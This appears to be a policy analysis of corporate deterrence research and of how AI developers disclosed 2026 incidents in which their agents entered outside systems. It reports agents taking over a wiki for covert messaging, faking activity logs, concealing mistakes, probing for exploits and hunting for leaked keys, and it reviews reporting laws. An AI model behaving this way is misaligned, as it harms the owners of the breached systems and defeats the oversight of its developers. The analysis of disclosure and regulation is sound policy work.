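Event studies estimate how much misconduct costs a company, but they don't show whether the company then behaves better. Criminologists have tested this more directly by comparing how often companies break the law under different kinds of enforcement. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 58 such studies, which means it converts their results into comparable figures and averages them.

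Schell-Busey and colleagues sorted the studies into four groups: laws, punishments such as fines, regulatory policy (which includes inspections), and combinations of these measures. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced companies' offending, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combined measures had a more consistent effect, on both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections along with some effort to educate or cooperate with the industry, and thought a mixture of measures would probably work best.

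The finding about inspections is less certain than it sounds. In a longer review published two years earlier, Simpson and colleagues, largely the same team, found that regulatory policy consistently deterred individuals but not companies. Its effects on companies were contradictory, and none was statistically significant. Because the conclusion changed this much between two reviews by largely the same researchers, it probably depends on which studies they included and how they grouped them.

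The earlier review also found that studies without an experiment, or without statistical controls for other influences, were more likely to find that enforcement worked as a deterrent. Older studies were also more likely to find this, perhaps because they were less rigorous. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may therefore come from poor research methods.

Neither review shows that fines are useless. In the 2014 review, most of the results for punishments pointed towards deterrence, but few were large or precise enough to rule out chance. Simpson and colleagues note that offenders are usually unlikely to be caught and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Under those conditions, the inequality in the first section predicts that fines will deter very little. These studies can test only the fines that governments have imposed, so they cannot show how companies would respond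 to much larger ones.

The same inequality suggests why combinations might do better, since inspections do little without a penalty and a fine does little without detection.

Studies of inspections are also hard to interpret when they rely on official records. If a regulator doubles its inspections, it may find more violations even though companies are committing fewer, and a study could then conclude that inspections had made companies worse. This may explain some of the contradictory results for companies. Other studies avoid official records by asking people what they would do in an imaginary situation, but a manager risks nothing by promising honesty in a survey.

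Both reviews measure corporate law-breaking in general, from price-fixing to pollution, and cover honest reporting only briefly. Simpson and colleagues give a company's failure to submit a report to a regulator as an example of a fairly minor, technical violation. But when a regulator relies on companies' own reports, this can be the most serious violation because it conceals the others.

To measure honesty, researchers need to compare companies' reports with an independent record, such as the FAA's automatic detections of aircraft that come too close together.

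## AI developers' disclosure of incidents in 2026

Nobody outside the AI companies keeps a record of what their models do. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had entered other organisations' systems without permission, mostly during training or tests. The public learned of some incidents from the developer and of others from the victim, outside researchers or the press. No American law clearly required the developers to report any of them, and lawyers disagree about whether European law did. These incidents therefore offer some evidence of what companies disclose when they risk little or no fine for staying silent.

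### Reporting duties and fines

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they decide it matters to investors, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A large developer could easily decide that its agent's break-in at another company does not matter to investors.

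California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law requires the report to include little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies (text of the law from Counsel Stack). These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that from the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

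The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. OpenAI has also signed a code of practice with fixed reporting deadlines. These are five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

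The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California. California can fine a developer with more than $500 million in revenue up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. Its maximum EU fine would exceed €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

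Article 101 of the Act supports a maximum fine of 3% for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading answers. The Next Web gives this figure, but Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million.

Suppose that reporting an incident would force a developer to suspend some training, at a cost of $50 million, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the incident anyway. By the same arithmetic as in the carmaker's case, reporting would be cheaper than not reporting only if the fine and the extra lost business together exceeded $200 million. California's fine would contribute $1 million of that. The European maximum fine for Alphabet would be enough by itself even if the chance of discovery were only about 0.5%.

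But the Commission may never impose such a fine. Christoph notes that the Commission's early proceedings against online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, produced no fines in the first year. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had only 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

### How the incidents came to light

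| Incident | Who discovered it | When the developer knew | Whom it told, and when | Did the law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | Weeks before it confirmed the incident | The public on 5 September; accounts of its report to the EU conflict | Not in California; unclear in the EU |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, a software registry, May | Outside researchers | Not known | The public, after the researchers published; no formal EU report by 18 September | Unclear in the EU |
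| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | By 12 August | The Australian government on 10 September | No law clearly did |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Had seen irregular activity in May | The public on 21 July; also the EU | California said no; disputed in the EU |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Apparently Anthropic | Not known | The public at the end of July | Not in California; disputed in the EU |
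| Google: three companies | Not known | Nearly two months before it told the public | The public, after a journalist asked | No law clearly did |
| Meta: outside systems | Not known | Not known | The public, some time after OpenAI's July disclosure | Not in California |

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, possibly before its public announcement. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament but does not work for the AI Office, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI's first account described a break-in at one company, and a second victim emerged later, according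 to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents days after OpenAI disclosed its own (Fortune, 2026), and later published a detailed assessment of them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta has also publicised an incident.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public almost two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The delay doesn't show whether Google had already told the three companies, which would have mattered more to them than a public announcement.

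OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the incident until researchers found the wiki. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it.

A Commission spokesperson later told Reuters that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki incident, but would not say when. Yet Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. According to Euractiv, the company had not filed a formal report about RubyGems either, where researchers said its agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

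### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's apology

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts about it. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found this only after the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an inbox for security reports from the public.

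The government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI could easily have told a minister directly, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

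OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote, "We also should have handled our response better," and apologized: "We are sorry". According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

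OpenAI's reason for waiting resembles one of GM's. GM's staff delayed the ignition switch recall partly because they wanted an answer to every question NHTSA might ask. Both companies could have sent a brief warning first and the details later. Services Australia needed the warning most, because it could not fix the weakness in its server until it knew about it. OpenAI would have missed California's 15-day deadline by two weeks if the law had covered the breach.

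### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, its term for models behaving in ways that nobody intended, and described six more incidents. These included models trying to conceal mistakes, searching for leaked access keys and uploading files to public websites. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) that the company was making these disclosures voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. Chen blamed the incidents on weak security controls and on models improving faster than OpenAI had expected.

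Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case. The company promises to publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. But complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would probably have gone on that track, so the new deadlines might not have changed either disclosure.

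OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on, much as GM's committee decided when a fault counted as a safety defect. Employees who disagree with a decision can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside the company has a say. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published it. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, so the company may have discovered the October incident late.

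### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share a definition of a critical safety incident, which sets a very high threshold. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and one of those requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

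In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might involve deception and probably occurred outside a test of that kind. They thought the higher risk of catastrophe would be hard to establish. They were unsure about deception because nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

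Snow had given California's view more than two weeks earlier, without that evidence. He may still have been right, because the breach injured nobody and apparently did limited financial damage. The law's weakness is that a developer must judge within 15 days whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe. As Arnold and Llerena argue, governments want incident reports precisely to find this out.

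State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Since the breach, OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Confidential reports make compliance hard for the public to judge.

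### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach. It limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, said the report "did a good job" but left open what OpenAI had known and when.

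The law firms that investigated GM and Cruise were working for those companies, so they had reasons to be lenient, but they could examine who had known about the danger and what those people did next. METR and Redwood could explain the agents' behaviour but could not determine whether OpenAI had ignored a warning in May. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation, which may address that question.

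### The inquiry in Europe

The Commission began talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before its enforcement powers took effect. In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, without naming the recipients. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. By early December the Commission had apparently announced no finding or fine.

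Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. Some lawyers also say that the Act exempts research and testing, and that the duty to report applies to models already on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

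The case for a duty to report is fairly strong, however. The Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the five-day deadline in the code of practice would make little sense otherwise. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. If the narrower reading is right, the Act would miss many of the incidents developers have disclosed so far, because they happened in training or testing.

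### How voluntary the disclosures were

The Medicare breach is the best evidence that a developer will report an incident without a clear legal duty. Nobody in Australia had noticed the intrusion, so under the simple model of concealment OpenAI would have said nothing. Anthropic also seems to have disclosed its incidents before anyone else exposed them. Such honesty may be partly self-interested. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, so managers can't be sure their staff would keep a secret.

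Other disclosures look less voluntary. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face had announced it and the company's co-founder had begun to suspect a leading AI laboratory. In four of the seven incidents in the table, a victim, researcher or journalist knew about the incident before the developer spoke publicly. The table leaves out incidents that nobody has revealed, so it cannot show what share of incidents developers disclose.

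Reputation may not add much pressure. Hugging Face and Services Australia were outsiders to the test runs, and under Karpoff's rule a company should lose little business by harming outsiders. Searching for past incidents can also hurt an honest developer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, then apologised publicly and faced questions from a parliamentary inquiry. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, which is the problem Arlen identified in companies generally.

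### Reporting near misses and tests

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research group GovAI on 18 September, makes seven proposals for better laws. The most valuable is probably the one that would require developers to report incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, because so many of the known cases happened there. Arnold and Llerena add that developers may give their most capable models to their own staff long before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

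GovAI also wants developers to report near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents alongside events that caused harm. A regulator can easily overlook such reports among thousands of others, as happened with the warnings before the Washington collision.

An AI regulator could have the same problem on a larger scale, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs and almost any model error might have caused harm in other circumstances. A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Lawmakers could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is harmed. Records kept by the system's owner would then provide some check on the developer's honesty.

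That check works only if victims can tell whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not at first know that OpenAI's models were behind it. GovAI therefore proposes more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, which would raise the detection probability.

Developers could also report in two stages, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, with a simple notice first and a full account after the emergency. This would remove OpenAI's main reason for delay in the Medicare case. Arnold and Llerena also warn against requiring companies to report only what they find in a risk assessment, because a company could avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment or none. They propose a minimum standard for the assessment, similar to Arlen and Kraakman's duty to monitor.

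### Records, investigators and safe harbours

GovAI also proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve. GM's case shows the need for this, because its own investigators could not tell from the parts list that the ignition switch had changed. AI developers face the added difficulty that their models can tamper with records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their own logs. A useful rule would require at least one copy of the data that the models cannot alter. The rule would also stop companies from protecting themselves by keeping poor records.

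GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents. The NTSB is a good model, because its report on the Washington collision examined the FAA's failures as well as the crews' actions. An AI investigator would need similar freedom to examine what managers knew. It would also need legal power to obtain evidence, so that the company under investigation could not decide which dates and topics the investigation covered.

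GovAI proposes testing safe harbours to encourage early, candid incident reports. Evidence from aviation is encouraging for individual pilots but weaker for companies. Southwest avoided a penalty under the FAA's disclosure programme while it kept flying aircraft that had missed their inspections. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore depend on the company stopping the dangerous activity and warning the victim at once.

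It also needs a serious penalty for failing to report, or a developer gains little by reporting. In California, protection from the fine would be worth at most $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to persuade a company worried about lawsuits or a long suspension of its research. The EU's higher maximum fine would allow a much larger discount. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission already tells developers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't guarantee that they won't be fined.

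GovAI's last proposal is to require developers to plan repairs, and to have someone check that they make those repairs and share the lessons with other companies. In aviation, the clearest failure of this step came before the Washington collision. The AI Office has so few people to evaluate models that it could easily repeat that failure if it receives many more reports.

### The auditors promised at the White House

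OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September and committed to four layers of controls and to audits, according to Fischer and Presta. The accord is voluntary, and a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict.

Honda's experience suggests that audits can help, since its second outside audit found little left to correct. But a regulator had ordered Honda to pay for the audits and publish them.

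The accord's audits would be most useful for honest reporting if auditors could search a developer's logs themselves. They could then count how often agents had entered outside systems and compare that count with the number of incidents the developer had disclosed. If the developer had to publish both numbers, outsiders could see for the first time how much it had left out.
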